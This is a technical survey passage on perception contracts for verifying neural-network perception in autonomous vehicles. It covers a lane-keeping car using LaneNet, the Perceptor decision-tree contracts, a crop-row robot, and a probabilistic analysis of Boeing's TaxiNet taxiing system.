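|x′| ≤ max(|x|, 0.5)

A car within half a metre of the centre may now end up anywhere in that zone, which allows errors of up to 1 metre either way at the centre. Nothing changes further out, so a car that starts 1.5 metres from the centre still never gets more than 1.5 metres away. The table gives the permitted errors in metres.

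| True offset x | Stay in the lane | Never move further out | Relaxed within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −4 to 4 | 0 only | −1 to 1 |
| 0.2 | −3.8 to 4.2 | −0.2 to 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.2 |
| 0.5 | −3.5 to 4.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 | −0.5 to 1.5 |
| 1 | −3 to 5 | −1 to 3 | −1 to 3 |
| 2 | −2 to 6 | −2 to 6 | −2 to 6 |

Under the relaxed requirement, the best single bound is 0.5 metres, and the tightest spot is exactly where the relaxation ends.

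For a car with a heading, "further from where it should be" needs a definition that combines distance and angle. Control engineers use a Lyapunov function for this, which is a non-negative number V that equals zero in the desired state. For their lane-keeping car, Astorga and colleagues chose V = √(d² + ψ²), where d is the cross-track error (the distance from the centre line, in metres) and ψ is the heading error (the angle to the lane, in radians). The relaxed requirement is

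V(d′, ψ′) ≤ max(V(d, ψ), ρ)

where ρ is the threshold. In their study the car starts at most 1.2 metres from the centre and at most 15 degrees off the lane's direction, so V is at most 1.23 at the start. With a threshold of 1, V can never rise above 1.23, and neither can d. The lane extends 2 metres to each side, so the car stays inside it.

The choice of V determines where the permitted error shrinks towards zero. Hsieh and colleagues also tried setting V to the size of the steering correction that the controller would make with perfect perception. That correction is zero for a centred, aligned car, but also for an off-centre car that is already heading back at the right angle. With this V and no relaxation, the permitted error shrinks towards zero along a line of states. When V combines distance and angle, the error shrinks towards zero only around the centred, aligned state.

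### The largest set of tolerable errors

Each invariant has a largest correct contract, which permits an estimate for a ground truth whenever acting on that estimate preserves the invariant. Any other correct contract permits only some of these estimates. Astorga and colleagues call the set of all such pairs of ground truth and estimate Γ. The toy car's contract for staying in the lane, from 2x − 4 to 2x + 4, is the largest one.

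For the safety proof alone, Γ is always the best choice because it is the easiest for a network to conform to. Finding it took one line of algebra for the toy car, but it is harder for real steering, which involves trigonometry and quantities that the ground truth leaves out, such as speed. An estimate belongs to Γ only if it is tolerable for all the values those quantities may take. In an example from Astorga and colleagues, a car drives in the rightmost of three lanes, but the network detects only two lanes and places the car in the left one. The resulting steering preserves the invariant at low speed but not at higher speed, so the estimate is not in Γ.

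They warn that Γ may not be expressible in any reasonable symbolic logic, so they look for a simpler contract inside it. An estimate outside the simpler contract may be harmless, because that contract may exclude some tolerable errors. Even if an estimate falls outside Γ and breaks the invariant, the car may still be safely on the road.

Păsăreanu and colleagues compute something close to Γ for the taxiing aircraft without looking at the network. Their "weakest assumption" describes all sequences of estimates that keep the aircraft safe, so a perception system satisfies it exactly when the aircraft is safe with that system. From it they derive simpler but somewhat stricter rules that relate a single ground truth to its permitted estimates, much like a contract.

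One of the rules covers an aircraft that is between 2.7 and 8 metres from the centre line and heading away from it at more than 11.66 degrees. The model sorts estimates into nine boxes, formed by three ranges of distance and three of heading, and the rule permits three of them. One is the correct box. In another, the network wrongly places the aircraft near the centre line but gets its heading right. In the third, it gets the distance right but wrongly reports that the aircraft is roughly parallel to the line. Estimates in all three boxes make the controller turn the aircraft back towards the line, which is all that safety requires in that position.

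Li and colleagues point out that weakest assumptions do not depend on the actual perception module, whereas a contract uses data from it. A contract can therefore be much smaller than Γ and give more information about the network's actual behavior. That information helps an engineer find where perception is weak, even if a larger set would have been enough for the proof.

### When no contract exists

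A larger M(x) makes conformance easier to satisfy but correctness harder. If M(x) contains every possible estimate, all networks conform, but the controller may receive an estimate that steers the car off the road. If M(x) is empty, correctness holds trivially, but no network conforms. Hsieh and colleagues describe the same tradeoff for contracts shaped like a ball around a typical estimate. A larger radius covers more of the network's outputs, but if it is too large, the ball includes an estimate that breaks the invariant.

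Whether anything fits between the two limits has an exact answer. Let H(x) be the set of estimates that the module actually produces in state x, under all the conditions in E:

H(x) = { h(s(x, e)) : e in E }

Conformance means that M(x) contains H(x), and correctness means that M(x) lies inside Γ(x), the set of estimates that Γ permits for x. A contract therefore exists exactly when H(x) lies inside Γ(x) for every state x in R. If the module produces one intolerable estimate in any of these states under any covered condition, no contract exists for that invariant.

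An engineer in this position can improve the network or change the controller, but it may be enough to narrow the conditions the proof covers. Suppose fog makes the toy car's network underestimate the car's offset by 2.5 metres at the right-hand edge, while in clear weather its errors never exceed 1.5 metres. No contract covers both kinds of weather, because only underestimates of up to 2 metres are tolerable at that edge. If E excludes fog, a contract exists, but the proof then applies only in clear weather. Li and colleagues automate this kind of narrowing for landing aircraft.

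Choosing a different invariant can also help. If the toy car's perception can be off by up to 1.5 metres in either direction at every offset, the car has no contract for the invariant |x| ≤ 1, which tolerates at most 1 metre of error when a single bound applies at all offsets. It does have a contract for |x| ≤ 2, which still covers a car that starts within 1 metre of the centre. The lack of a contract for one invariant therefore doesn't show that the car is unsafe, because the engineer may have tried to prove a stronger invariant than necessary.

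### Why a network verifier cannot check conformance

An ordinary software contract relates a program's input to its output, while a perception contract relates a network's output to the ground truth, which the network never receives. Astorga and colleagues liken ground truth to a ghost variable, which program verification uses in the specification but which does not appear in the running program.

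Suppose the network turns an image into the estimate −0.1, which places the toy car 10 centimetres left of centre. If the camera took the image 1 metre right of centre, the estimate meets the contract, since M(1) runs from −2 to 6. If the camera took it at the right-hand edge, the estimate breaks the contract, since M(2) runs from 0 to 8. A verifier that receives only the pixels and the network cannot determine which case applies.

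Mitra and colleagues conclude that verification tools for neural networks cannot check perception contracts. Astorga and colleagues also rule out a formal proof of conformance, but in discussing related work they suggest that such tools can check a network against a contract. Both statements can be right, depending on whether the verifier is given a mathematical model of the camera. Together, the camera model and the network form a function from states to estimates, and conformance is a property of that function's inputs and outputs. The geometric method of Estornell and colleagues links states and images in this way, but the result then holds only for the modelled camera.

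### The objection that the problem has only moved

A sceptic can argue that contracts achieve little. Nobody could prove that the network correctly handles images of a car 50 centimetres left of centre, because nobody could specify which images those are. With a contract, the safety proof instead assumes that the network conforms to M on those same images, which nobody can prove either. Hsieh and colleagues concede that the verification problem is "now shifted" to proving that M covers the perception system, and they don't attempt to prove this formally.

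Astorga and colleagues reply that conformance can be tested. The tester takes an image for which the camera's true position is known, runs the network on it, and checks whether the estimate lies in M(x). The tester doesn't have to define a lane in terms of pixels, because the known position serves as the ground truth. Testers can deliberately include rare and borderline cases.

Before contracts were proposed, developers could compare estimates with labels, but they lacked a way to decide which errors were acceptable. An average error of 10 centimetres might be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another, and the test would not show which. With a contract, they derive the acceptable errors from the vehicle's safety requirement. Păsăreanu and colleagues note that their rules give a more relaxed test than the usual one, because an estimate can differ from the truth and still pass. They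 suggest that training could use the same relaxed goal, which might produce a better network, but leave this for future work.

A test against the contract also covers more than a test drive under the same conditions. If a car drives slowly past a badly painted junction and stays in its lane, the drive shows only that the estimates were good enough at that speed. If the estimates lie in the contract, they would also have preserved the invariant at every other speed and on every other road surface that the environment model allows. But the camera might produce different images on a wet road, and those images need their own tests.

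Replacing "the network perceives correctly" with conformance to a contract gives the proof an assumption that can be stated formally and refuted by a single labelled image. Testing still can't prove conformance, because the contract must hold for every state in R and all conditions in E, and a test set contains finitely many images. Li and colleagues expect that perception modules in real environments will rarely conform perfectly, so they measure the fraction of estimates that fall inside the contract. The induction needs conformance at every step, so a fraction below 100% leaves a gap in the proof that only a statistical argument can address.

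Part of the original difficulty also remains in E. Miao and colleagues rely on experts to name the conditions that affect perception most, such as fog or rain. If the experts forget low sun, the tests may not include it, and the module can pass every test but still violate the contract when the sun is low.

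## Lane keeping: building contracts from simulated images

Researchers at the University of Illinois developed two methods for building contracts from simulated images and tested both on the same simulated car, which steers using LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues published the first method in 2021. Its contracts permit estimates within a circle around the network's usual answer. In 2023, Astorga and colleagues' program Perceptor replaced the circles with decision trees, which can describe more complicated shapes. According to Mitra and colleagues, both methods always enforce correctness and, within that limit, maximize conformance with the collected images.

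### The car and its controller

The car is a Polaris GEM e2, a small electric vehicle, in the robot simulator Gazebo. It drives along a straight lane 4 metres wide. Let x be its position along the lane, y the distance of its front axle's midpoint to the left of the centre line, and θ the angle by which it points to the left of the lane's direction. If the car moves at speed v with steering angle δ, its state one time step ΔT later is

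x′ = x + v cos(θ + δ) ΔT

y′ = y + v sin(θ + δ) ΔT

θ′ = θ + (v / L) sin(δ) ΔT

Engineers call this the bicycle model because it treats the car as having one front wheel and one rear wheel, here L = 1.75 metres apart. In most experiments v is 2.8 metres per second, or about 10 kilometres per hour. Astorga and colleagues use a time step of 0.05 seconds, in which the car covers 14 centimetres, while Hsieh and colleagues use 0.1 seconds. The worked examples below use the shorter step.

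The perception module estimates the cross-track error d and the heading error ψ. On this road d = −y and ψ = −θ, so positive values mean that the car is right of the centre line or points to the right. LaneNet contains two 18-layer networks, one to find the pixels that belong to lane markings and one to sort them into separate lines. Write d̂ and ψ̂ for the resulting estimates. A standard steering rule, the Stanley controller, turns them into a steering angle:

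δ = ψ̂ + arctan(K d̂ / v)

Here K is 0.45, and the controller never steers by more than 0.61 radians (35 degrees) either way. The first term points the front wheels along the lane. The second turns them towards the centre line, more sharply the further the car seems to be from it.

With perfect perception, the first term cancels the car's heading, so the front axle moves at an angle of arctan(K d / v) to the lane. If the car is 1 metre right of the centre line, that angle is 9.1 degrees, and one step brings the car 2.2 centimetres closer. An error in the heading estimate adds directly to the angle. A heading error of 10 degrees in the harmful direction is therefore enough to send the car away from the line when it is 1 metre off, and an error of 1 degree is enough when it is 10 centimetres off.

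Both methods use the function V = √(d² + ψ²) from the previous section. The strict requirement is that V never increases, while the relaxed one allows V to change freely below a threshold ρ.

### Circles of permitted estimates

Hsieh and colleagues first divide the car's possible starting states into a grid of cells. These states extend 1.2 metres to either side of the centre line and 15 degrees to either side of the lane's direction. In an 8 by 10 grid, for example, each cell spans 30 centimetres and 3 degrees. Each cell gets its own simple contract.

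They next run LaneNet on simulated images from the cell and compare its estimates with the ground truth. LaneNet's errors are partly systematic, so its average estimate in a cell can be far from the true value. Let z be the true pair (d, ψ) and ẑ the estimated pair. To capture this bias, they use linear regression to find a 2 × 2 matrix A and a pair of numbers b such that A z + b is close to ẑ on average.

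The contract permits every estimate within some radius r of A z + b. To find the largest radius that still satisfies correctness, Hsieh and colleagues solve an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖ẑ − (A z + b)‖

over all states in the cell and all estimates ẑ for which the next step increases V.

The solution is the distance to the nearest harmful estimate. In one of their examples, the cell contains cars that are 0.9 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line and point 12 to 15 degrees to the left. The solver has to search all those states because r must be safe for the worst of them. They use Gurobi, a commercial optimisation program, which also reports how far its answer may be from the true minimum. They subtract this amount from the radius. If no harmful estimate exists, the radius is infinite.

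The result for each cell is seven numbers: four in A, two in b, and r. A grid of 40 cells thus needs 280 numbers, far fewer than the number of parameters in LaneNet. Hsieh and colleagues wanted engineers to be able to read the description and see where perception is biased and where the car has little room for error.

The last check covers the software, because the proof so far concerns the mathematical controller, and the program that runs on the car can differ from it. For instance, a C program computes the arctangent of K d / v with a library function that avoids dividing by zero. Hsieh and colleagues wrote the controller and the bicycle model in C and replaced the perception module with a function that may return any estimate in the circle. CBMC, a tool that checks C programs for every possible input, confirmed that the invariant holds.

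The construction cannot guarantee that LaneNet's outputs stay inside the circles, as Hsieh (2023) acknowledges in *Abstractions for Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis that presents the method again. The only evidence on whether they do comes from test images.

### Where LaneNet stays inside the circles

Hsieh and colleagues tested grids of 8 × 5, 8 × 10 and 8 × 20 cells. Even the finest took only 18 minutes to compute. The test images came from random positions on roads with two, four and six lanes, by day and at dawn, with at least 300 images per cell. For each cell they measured the share of LaneNet's estimates that lay inside the circle. They call this share "precision", though "coverage" is clearer.

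With a sample of 300 images, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives 90% confidence that a cell's true coverage is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured one. A measured 97% therefore supports a claim of at least 90.8% for that cell. Making such a claim for all 40 cells of the coarsest grid at once, with the same confidence, requires a margin of about 10 points.

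On the finest grid, several cells had coverage above 90%. Smaller cells help because a straight line fits LaneNet's behaviour better over a short range, and because a cell that excludes the states that tolerate the least error can have a larger radius. Coverage also rose when Hsieh and colleagues tested only on two-lane roads, because LaneNet's estimates varied less there.

Coverage was poor in two parts of every grid. One was the corners where the car is far to one side and points further outwards. These states are dangerous, and LaneNet performs badly in them. The other was the middle, where the car is centred and aligned with the lane, even though this is the safest position on the road.

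The strict requirement causes the failure in the middle because it tolerates almost no error there, so the safe radius is close to zero. LaneNet's bias can also make the average answer A z + b harmful, in which case no safe circle exists around it and coverage is zero by definition. Hsieh and colleagues relate this to a known result about controllers with limited resolution, which can bring a system close to its target but cannot hold it exactly there.

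They confirmed this explanation by relaxing the requirement that V never increase. V now only had to stay below 1.27, which still keeps the car well inside its lane. The gap in the middle disappeared, but the bad corners remained. This showed that the gap came from the proof technique and the corners from a weakness in perception. An engineer who saw only the strict result might have spent months trying to fix the gap by improving LaneNet.

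### What a circle leaves out

The shape of the permitted set also costs coverage. Take a car that is aligned with the lane and 1 metre right of the centre line. According to the equations above, V does not increase as long as the controller doesn't steer right, which means

ψ̂ + arctan(0.16 d̂) ≥ 0

If the heading estimate is exact, any distance estimate that places the car on the right-hand side is good enough, whether it is 20 centimetres or 3 metres. A circle around the true values cannot include all these estimates, because its radius is limited by the nearest harmful estimate, about 0.16 away. That estimate differs from the true values almost entirely in heading, by about 9 degrees. But the circle gives one radian the same weight as one metre, so it also limits the error in distance to 16 centimetres.

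The method allows other shapes, such as ellipses, which would recover part of the loss. These shapes would still be symmetric about the centre, even though only errors in one direction are harmful here.

The grid becomes a problem when perception estimates more than two quantities, because each added quantity multiplies the number of cells. As an alternative, Hsieh and colleagues divided the states into 32 parts, using four quadrants and eight bands of V. The number of bands need not grow with the number of quantities. Coverage was low in the same places as with the grid.

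They also ran the car with a circle contract in place of LaneNet. At each step the simulator picked a random estimate from the permitted circle and passed it to the controller. They used the coarsest grid and made 50 runs of 3 seconds, each starting 60 to 90 centimetres from the centre line. On average, the car's distance from its target state changed over time much as it did with LaneNet, and in both cases the result differed from that with perfect perception. So the circles capture some of LaneNet's typical bias. However, the car covers only about 8 metres of road in 3 seconds, and an average over runs gives little information about rare large errors.

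### Perceptor: learning from counterexamples

Astorga and colleagues set the more demanding goal of a contract that contains every harmless estimate LaneNet produced on the training images, however irregularly those estimates are distributed. To find such a contract, they use a method from program synthesis in which one program proposes a solution and another tries to refute it.

They first sort the training data. Each image gives a pair of ground truth and estimate, and Gurobi checks whether the invariant survives if the controller acts on that estimate. Pairs that pass become positive examples, and the others become negative examples. Perceptor then repeats three steps:

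1. A learning algorithm builds a decision tree that separates the positive examples from the negative ones without a single mistake. The tree is the proposed contract.
2. Gurobi searches all the pairs that the tree permits, including those that no image produced, for one that breaks the invariant.
3. If Gurobi finds such a pair, Perceptor adds it to the negative examples and returns to step 1. If none exists, the tree is a correct contract.

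If all the training images contain distance errors below 20 centimetres, there are no negative examples, and the simplest tree permits every error. Gurobi might then return a counterexample in which the estimate places the car on the wrong side of the line. The next tree has to exclude that estimate, and Gurobi searches for another harmful error that the tree still permits. Over several rounds, the counterexamples locate the boundary between tolerable and harmful errors near the data.

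The questions in the tree are simple comparisons, such as whether the sum or difference of certain quantities exceeds a constant. Simple questions keep the search in step 2 manageable. Astorga and colleagues tried two sets of quantities. One contains only the errors in distance and heading, so the permitted error is the same throughout a region. The other contains the true and estimated values separately, which lets the permitted error change with the car's position.

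### Reading one of the contracts

They print one contract in full. It applies to cars 0.6 to 1.2 metres left of the centre line that point 0.10 to 0.16 radians (about 6 to 9 degrees) back towards it. The estimates d̂ and ψ̂ should equal −y and −θ, so the perception errors are

p = y + d̂ for distance and q = θ + ψ̂ for heading.

A positive p places the car further right than it is, and a positive q makes it seem to point further right than it does. Either error makes the controller steer too far left, which for this car means outwards. In these terms, the tree contains two rules:

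- If p + q is below 0.163, the estimate is acceptable as long as q is below 0.132.
- If p + q is 0.163 or more, the estimate is acceptable only if p + q is below 0.415 and y + θ − ψ̂ is at least 0.859.

The first rule covers accurate estimates. It limits the harmful heading error to 0.132 radians, or 7.6 degrees. Unlike a circular bound, it sets no limit on errors in the other direction, because they only make the car turn back more sharply.

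The second rule allows some larger errors in the harmful direction, but only under a condition that depends on where the car is. When the car is 1.1 metres from the line and pointing 0.12 radians towards it, q must be at most 0.001. The distance estimate may then be wrong by up to about 40 centimetres, but the heading estimate has to be almost exact or wrong in the harmless direction.

The tree rejects some harmless estimates. Suppose a second car is 1 metre left of the line and points 0.13 radians towards it, and its heading estimate is exact. If LaneNet estimates a distance of 90 centimetres, the first rule accepts the estimate. If LaneNet estimates 80 centimetres, p is 0.2, so the second rule applies and rejects the estimate, even though the controller would still bring the car 1.8 centimetres closer to the line. The contract excludes this estimate because the learning algorithm only had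 to find some boundary between the examples.

Astorga and colleagues doubt that people could write such contracts by hand. An engineer can follow each comparison in the tree but couldn't get constants like 0.163 or 0.859 from the physics of the car. These constants come from LaneNet's errors in this region and from Gurobi's counterexamples.

### How often Perceptor succeeded

The training set consisted of 24,144 simulated images, drawn evenly from the starting states, the three road types and the two lighting conditions. Astorga and colleagues divided the states into 40 regions, with an average of about 600 images in each. They call a region safe if every training image in it preserves the invariant, and unsafe otherwise. In an unsafe region, Perceptor looks for a contract that contains only the images that preserve the invariant.

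The relaxed requirement used a threshold of ρ = 1. This change alone raised the number of safe regions from 22 to 30, because slight errors near the centre of the lane no longer counted as violations. Two further experiments allowed any speed between 2.5 and 3 metres per second, so an estimate had to be harmless at every speed in that range.

To test the contracts on new images, they simulated 800 drives of 20 seconds each, with at least 400 images per drive. They then measured accuracy, the share of estimates that a contract classified correctly as harmless or harmful. (They also call this measure "precision", but it is not the coverage that Hsieh and colleagues measured.)

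| Requirement | Contract uses | Safe regions solved | Accuracy in safe regions | Unsafe regions solved | Accuracy in unsafe regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | errors only | 18 of 22 | 90.4% | 13 of 18 | 90.7% |
| Strict | truth and estimate | 19 of 22 | 91.6% | 12 of 18 | 53.6% |
| Relaxed | errors only | 30 of 30 | 99.9% | 8 of 10 | 79.6% |
| Relaxed | truth and estimate | 26 of 30 | 99.9% | 7 of 10 | 88.6% |
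| Relaxed, varying speed | errors only | 28 of 30 | not reported | 8 of 10 | not reported |
| Relaxed, varying speed | truth and estimate | 30 of 30 | not reported | 10 of 10 | not reported |

Perceptor found a contract in 209 of 240 attempts. According to the paper's text, it succeeded for all 30 safe regions in the fourth row, but two of the paper's tables give 26. The shortfall is surprising because contracts that use truth and estimate can express everything that contracts using only errors can, so the four missing contracts exist and the search failed to find them. The search was also slow under the strict requirement, averaging between 6 and 17 minutes per region, depending on the experiment. Under the relaxed requirement, it averaged less than 2 minutes per safe region at constant speed and 4 to 5 minutes at varying speed.

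A correct contract never permits a harmful estimate, so its only mistakes are rejections of harmless ones. A correct contract with low accuracy is therefore of little use, but it is not dangerous. An accuracy of 53.6% means that 46.4% of the estimates in those regions were harmless but fell outside the contract.

A contract's high accuracy does not mean that LaneNet conforms to it. When the contract rejects a harmful estimate from LaneNet, it classifies the estimate correctly, but the safety proof fails at that step. This matters most in the unsafe regions, where harmful estimates occurred in the training data. The 99.9% figure is more encouraging in the safe regions under the relaxed requirement. The contracts, built from evenly spread positions, still fitted the positions that the car reached by driving.

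### Trees compared with circles

Astorga and colleagues also ran the circle method on their 40 regions, with the relaxed requirement and a constant speed. It took 5.3 seconds per region, compared with more than 90 for Perceptor. In safe regions, the circles contained 94.7% of the harmless training pairs on average and 64.2% in the worst region, while Perceptor's trees contained nearly all of them.

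The gap was much wider in unsafe regions. There the circles contained 51% of the harmless pairs on average, and none in one region. On new images from evenly spread positions, the circles classified 57% of the estimates correctly, compared with more than 96% for the trees.

The comparison somewhat favours Perceptor. Its averages leave out the regions where it found no contract (two or seven of the 40, depending on the quantities used). The circle method always returns an answer, even if the circle is empty, and it was not designed to include every harmless image. Still, the difference in unsafe regions is too large for these factors to explain. Harmful and harmless estimates lie close together there, and a boundary made of several straight pieces can follow the gap between them.

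### A robot between rows of corn

Both groups repeated their experiments on CropFollow, a system that steers a small farm robot between two rows of crops. Almost every component differs from the car's. The robot turns by driving its wheels at different speeds, and its network, ResNet-18, estimates the robot's heading and its distance from the middle of the row. The corn rows are 76 centimetres apart, so the robot hits the plants if it strays more than 38 centimetres from the middle. It must also stay within 30 degrees of the row's direction, because beyond that the camera faces the plants and perception fails.

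Astorga and colleagues therefore had to choose a different V, one that limits both quantities:

V = √((3d + 0.75ψ)² + (2ψ)²)

V is at most 1.024 for the robot's starting states. If V never exceeds that value, the distance stays below 36.5 centimetres and the angle below 29.4 degrees, both just inside the limits.

With 7,733 simulated images of five kinds of field, Perceptor found contracts for all 14 safe regions. It found contracts for only four of the 11 unsafe regions when they used errors alone, but for all 11 when they used both truth and estimate. On 400 test drives, accuracy was 100% in the safe regions and, with contracts that used truth and estimate, 99.5% in the unsafe ones. Hsieh and colleagues found the same pattern with circles as for the car. Coverage was low near the target state and in the dangerous corners, and higher with smaller cells. The methods therefore do not depend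 on anything specific to LaneNet or to cars, though V must be redesigned for each vehicle.

### Where the lane-keeping proof has gaps

Astorga and colleagues report that LaneNet often fails when the car is near the edge of the road and the camera faces outwards, and that the controller then drives the car off the road. Some of the training images show these failures. Perceptor can still produce contracts for those regions, but the contracts cover only the images on which LaneNet's output is harmless, and LaneNet is known to violate them on the rest. The safety theorem requires LaneNet to satisfy its contract wherever the car can go, so it does not apply to the full set of starting states.

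Leaving out the bad regions isn't enough to repair the proof. A contract for one region guarantees that a step from that region preserves the invariant, but that step may lead into another region. The relaxed invariant limits V to 1.23, which would allow a heading error of up to 70 degrees, while the 40 regions only extend to 15 degrees. A car that starts near the centre is unlikely to turn that far, but the invariant doesn't rule it out. A proof for a whole drive would need either contracts for headings beyond 15 degrees or a stronger invariant that keeps the car within the regions where LaneNet conforms.

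Some of Perceptor's contracts also lack a complete proof of correctness. Gurobi approximates trigonometric functions and rounds numbers, so it sometimes returns a spurious counterexample, a pair that the contract already excludes. Astorga and colleagues check each counterexample with Z3, a solver for logical formulas. If every counterexample is spurious, they accept the contract, though they concede that they have not proved it safe. They do not report how many contracts they accepted this way. A solver with guaranteed error bounds for sines and arctangents could determine whether these contracts are safe, without any new images.

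Conformance is harder to establish, and Miao and colleagues point out that the lane-keeping work did so only empirically, from recorded inputs and outputs. Those recordings all come from one simulator and show straight roads by day or at dawn. Hsieh and colleagues expect the same procedure to work with a real vehicle, at a higher cost.

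## Aircraft taxiing: from a table of errors to a probability of leaving the taxiway

If a network produces even one intolerable estimate in a state the vehicle can reach, the safety theorem for perception contracts no longer applies, and the engineer can't tell from it how often the vehicle would fail. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) assumed that the network would make errors, counted them on test images, and calculated how likely they are to cause an accident. They studied an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along airport taxiways.

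### TaxiNet and its two requirements

The system keeps a taxiing aircraft near the painted centre line. Its perception module, TaxiNet, is a 24-layer network that estimates the aircraft's cross-track error and heading error from 360-by-200-pixel colour images taken by an onboard camera. On 11,108 test images supplied by Boeing, its estimates were off by an average of 1.185 metres and 7.86 degrees.

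Boeing required the aircraft to stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because any farther would put it off the taxiway. The aircraft also had to point within 35 degrees of the line's direction, because a larger angle would make it hard to manoeuvre.

The analysis needs a finite number of states, so Păsăreanu's group divided both quantities into bins. The distance has five bins, each 3.2 metres wide, from far left to far right, with the middle one centred on the line. The heading has three bins of about 23 degrees each, for left, straight and right. An estimate counts as correct if it falls into the same bin as the true value. TaxiNet's distance estimate is correct in 62% of the images and its heading estimate in 70%.

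### From counts to probabilities

A confusion matrix is a table that counts, for each true class, how often a classifier reported each class. Developers routinely make such tables for object detectors and for networks like TaxiNet. The table below gives TaxiNet's counts for the heading, with each count's share of its row total in brackets.

| True heading | Estimated left | Estimated straight | Estimated right |
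|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 (95.7%) | 91 (4.3%) | 0 |
| Straight | 2,139 (30.4%) | 4,748 (67.5%) | 148 (2.1%) |
| Right | 211 (10.7%) | 744 (37.7%) | 1,017 (51.6%) |

The shares serve as probabilities. If C(s, z) is the number of images with true state s and estimate z, then

α(s, z) = C(s, z) / (sum of row s)

is the estimated probability that the camera and network together produce z in state s. The full table α is a probabilistic abstraction. It takes the place of the camera, the weather and the network in the analysis. Its size depends only on the number of bins, so the method works equally well for a network with a billion parameters.

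In 211 images the aircraft points right but TaxiNet estimates that it points left, and these errors turn out to matter most. Its distance estimates put the aircraft on the wrong side of the line in only eight images. Păsăreanu and colleagues write that TaxiNet makes no "blatant" errors, such as confusing left with right, which is nearly true for distance but not for heading.

The next step puts α together with the controller and the dynamics. The controller has three commands and chooses among them by a fixed rule:

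| Estimated position | Heading left | Heading straight | Heading right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left of the line | turn right | turn right | go straight |
| On the line | turn right | go straight | turn left |
| Right of the line | go straight | turn left | turn left |

The dynamics are just as simple. A turn changes the heading by one bin, and the aircraft then moves one distance bin towards the side it now faces. If it already faces right and turns right again, its heading exceeds 35 degrees.

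The probability of moving from state s to a given next state is now the sum of α(s, z) over all estimates z whose command produces that next state. Because these probabilities depend only on the present state, the system is a discrete-time Markov chain. PRISM, a program for analysing such chains, can then calculate how likely the aircraft is to leave the taxiway or exceed the heading limit within a given number of steps.

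### Two control steps by hand

For a short taxi run, the probability is simple enough to work out on a pocket calculator. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. It can exceed the heading limit within two steps only by turning twice in the same direction.

The calculation uses the heading table and some of the distance probabilities. When the aircraft is on the line, TaxiNet places it there with probability 0.842, to the left with probability 0.010 and to the right with probability 0.148. The published model treats errors in distance and heading as independent, so the calculation multiplies their probabilities.

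The controller turns right at the first step if TaxiNet reports "on the line, pointing left", or "left of the line" together with a straight or left heading:

0.842 × 0.304 + 0.010 × (0.675 + 0.304) = 0.266

The aircraft is now one bin to the right of the line and points right. From there TaxiNet places it on the line with probability 0.339 and to the left of it with 0.001. The controller turns right again with probability

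0.339 × 0.107 + 0.001 × (0.377 + 0.107) = 0.037

The factor 0.107 comes from the 211 images in which TaxiNet confused left and right. Multiplying the probabilities of the two steps gives 0.266 × 0.037, or 0.98%. Two left turns in a row add only about 5 in a million, because TaxiNet never mistook a left heading for a right one. So the chance of a heading violation within two control steps is about 1%.

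Leaving the taxiway takes at least three steps, for example a right turn followed by two steps straight ahead. The same method gives a 0.91% chance of leaving in three steps, and the aircraft is more than 100 times as likely to leave on the right as on the left. The chance of breaking either requirement is about 17.5% after ten steps and about 46% after 29.

These figures don't estimate Boeing's accident rate, because the model's movements are coarse. A single mistaken command turns the aircraft by a whole heading bin and moves it 3.2 metres sideways, whereas a real controller could make a small correction and take a new reading. The comparison between left and right is more reliable because it comes directly from the counts. Păsăreanu's group suspect that the camera's position explains the difference, and a developer could respond by training on more images with the aircraft pointing right.

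The probabilities also depend on how Boeing collected the images. The method assumes that the images for each state are independent draws from the same distribution that the aircraft will encounter in service. A bin 3.2 metres wide makes this assumption harder to satisfy, because the test images may cluster near the middle of the bin while the aircraft mostly taxis near the edge. The table would then be wrong for that aircraft even if the light, the taxiway and the network were unchanged.

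### Discarding doubtful images

Some of TaxiNet's errors can be recognised from the values of its neurons. Păsăreanu's group used a tool called Prophecy to look for patterns in these values that occur with estimates wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. In a separate set of 5,554 images, one such pattern occurred in 755, and TaxiNet was wrong on all of them.

They turned the most common patterns into a run-time guard. If an image matches one of them, the system discards the image and takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 (82.1%) pass. On those images, TaxiNet classifies 66% of the distances and 76% of the headings correctly. The rate at which it reports a right heading as left, the error that caused most of the trouble in the worked example, falls from 10.7% to 4.8%.

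With the new tables, the modelled chance of a heading violation within two steps falls from 0.98% to 0.43%, and the chance of leaving the taxiway within three steps falls from 0.91% to 0.40%. The guard therefore more than halves both risks over these short horizons, while discarding fewer than one image in five.

In the model, an abort requires ten failures in a row, which has a probability of 0.179 to the tenth power, or about 3 in 100 million, at each step. This calculation assumes that each picture is drawn independently, but successive frames on a real taxiway look much alike, so a shadow that triggers the guard once may well trigger it ten times.

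The model also uses the same pass rate, 82.1%, for every state. In the published counts, 95% of the images with a left heading pass, but only 79% of those with a straight heading do. Păsăreanu and colleagues mention that the model could use a separate rate for each state, and the data for this already exist.

### How far the confidence intervals reach

A share of 10.7% in a test set is only an estimate of the true rate. To account for this, the group used a second program, FACT, which uses the counts themselves to calculate confidence intervals for the probability of breaking each requirement, at confidence levels from 95% to 99%.

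PRISM needs less than a tenth of a second for 29 control steps. FACT could not get beyond three control steps (a horizon of 4) within two hours. It has to express the risk as one algebraic formula in all the unknown probabilities, then find its largest and smallest values. Both tasks grow quickly with the number of steps.

To get even the three-step result, the group had to leave out every error that did not occur in the data, such as a left heading reported as right. At 95% confidence, an error that never occurs in 2,101 images could still have a true rate as high as 0.14%. With these errors included, FACT could compute the interval for only two steps, and only for the heading requirement without the guard. Including them hardly changed that interval, which is somewhat reassuring, but rare errors have more chances to do harm on a longer drive. The modelled aircraft needs at least three steps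 to leave the taxiway, so these intervals cover little of what an airport would want to know. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) puts intervals into the error table itself.

### Separate tables for bright and dark

Boeing's images include bright and dark scenes, and the 2023 tables mix them. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) separated the two and found that TaxiNet puts the heading in the correct bin for 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

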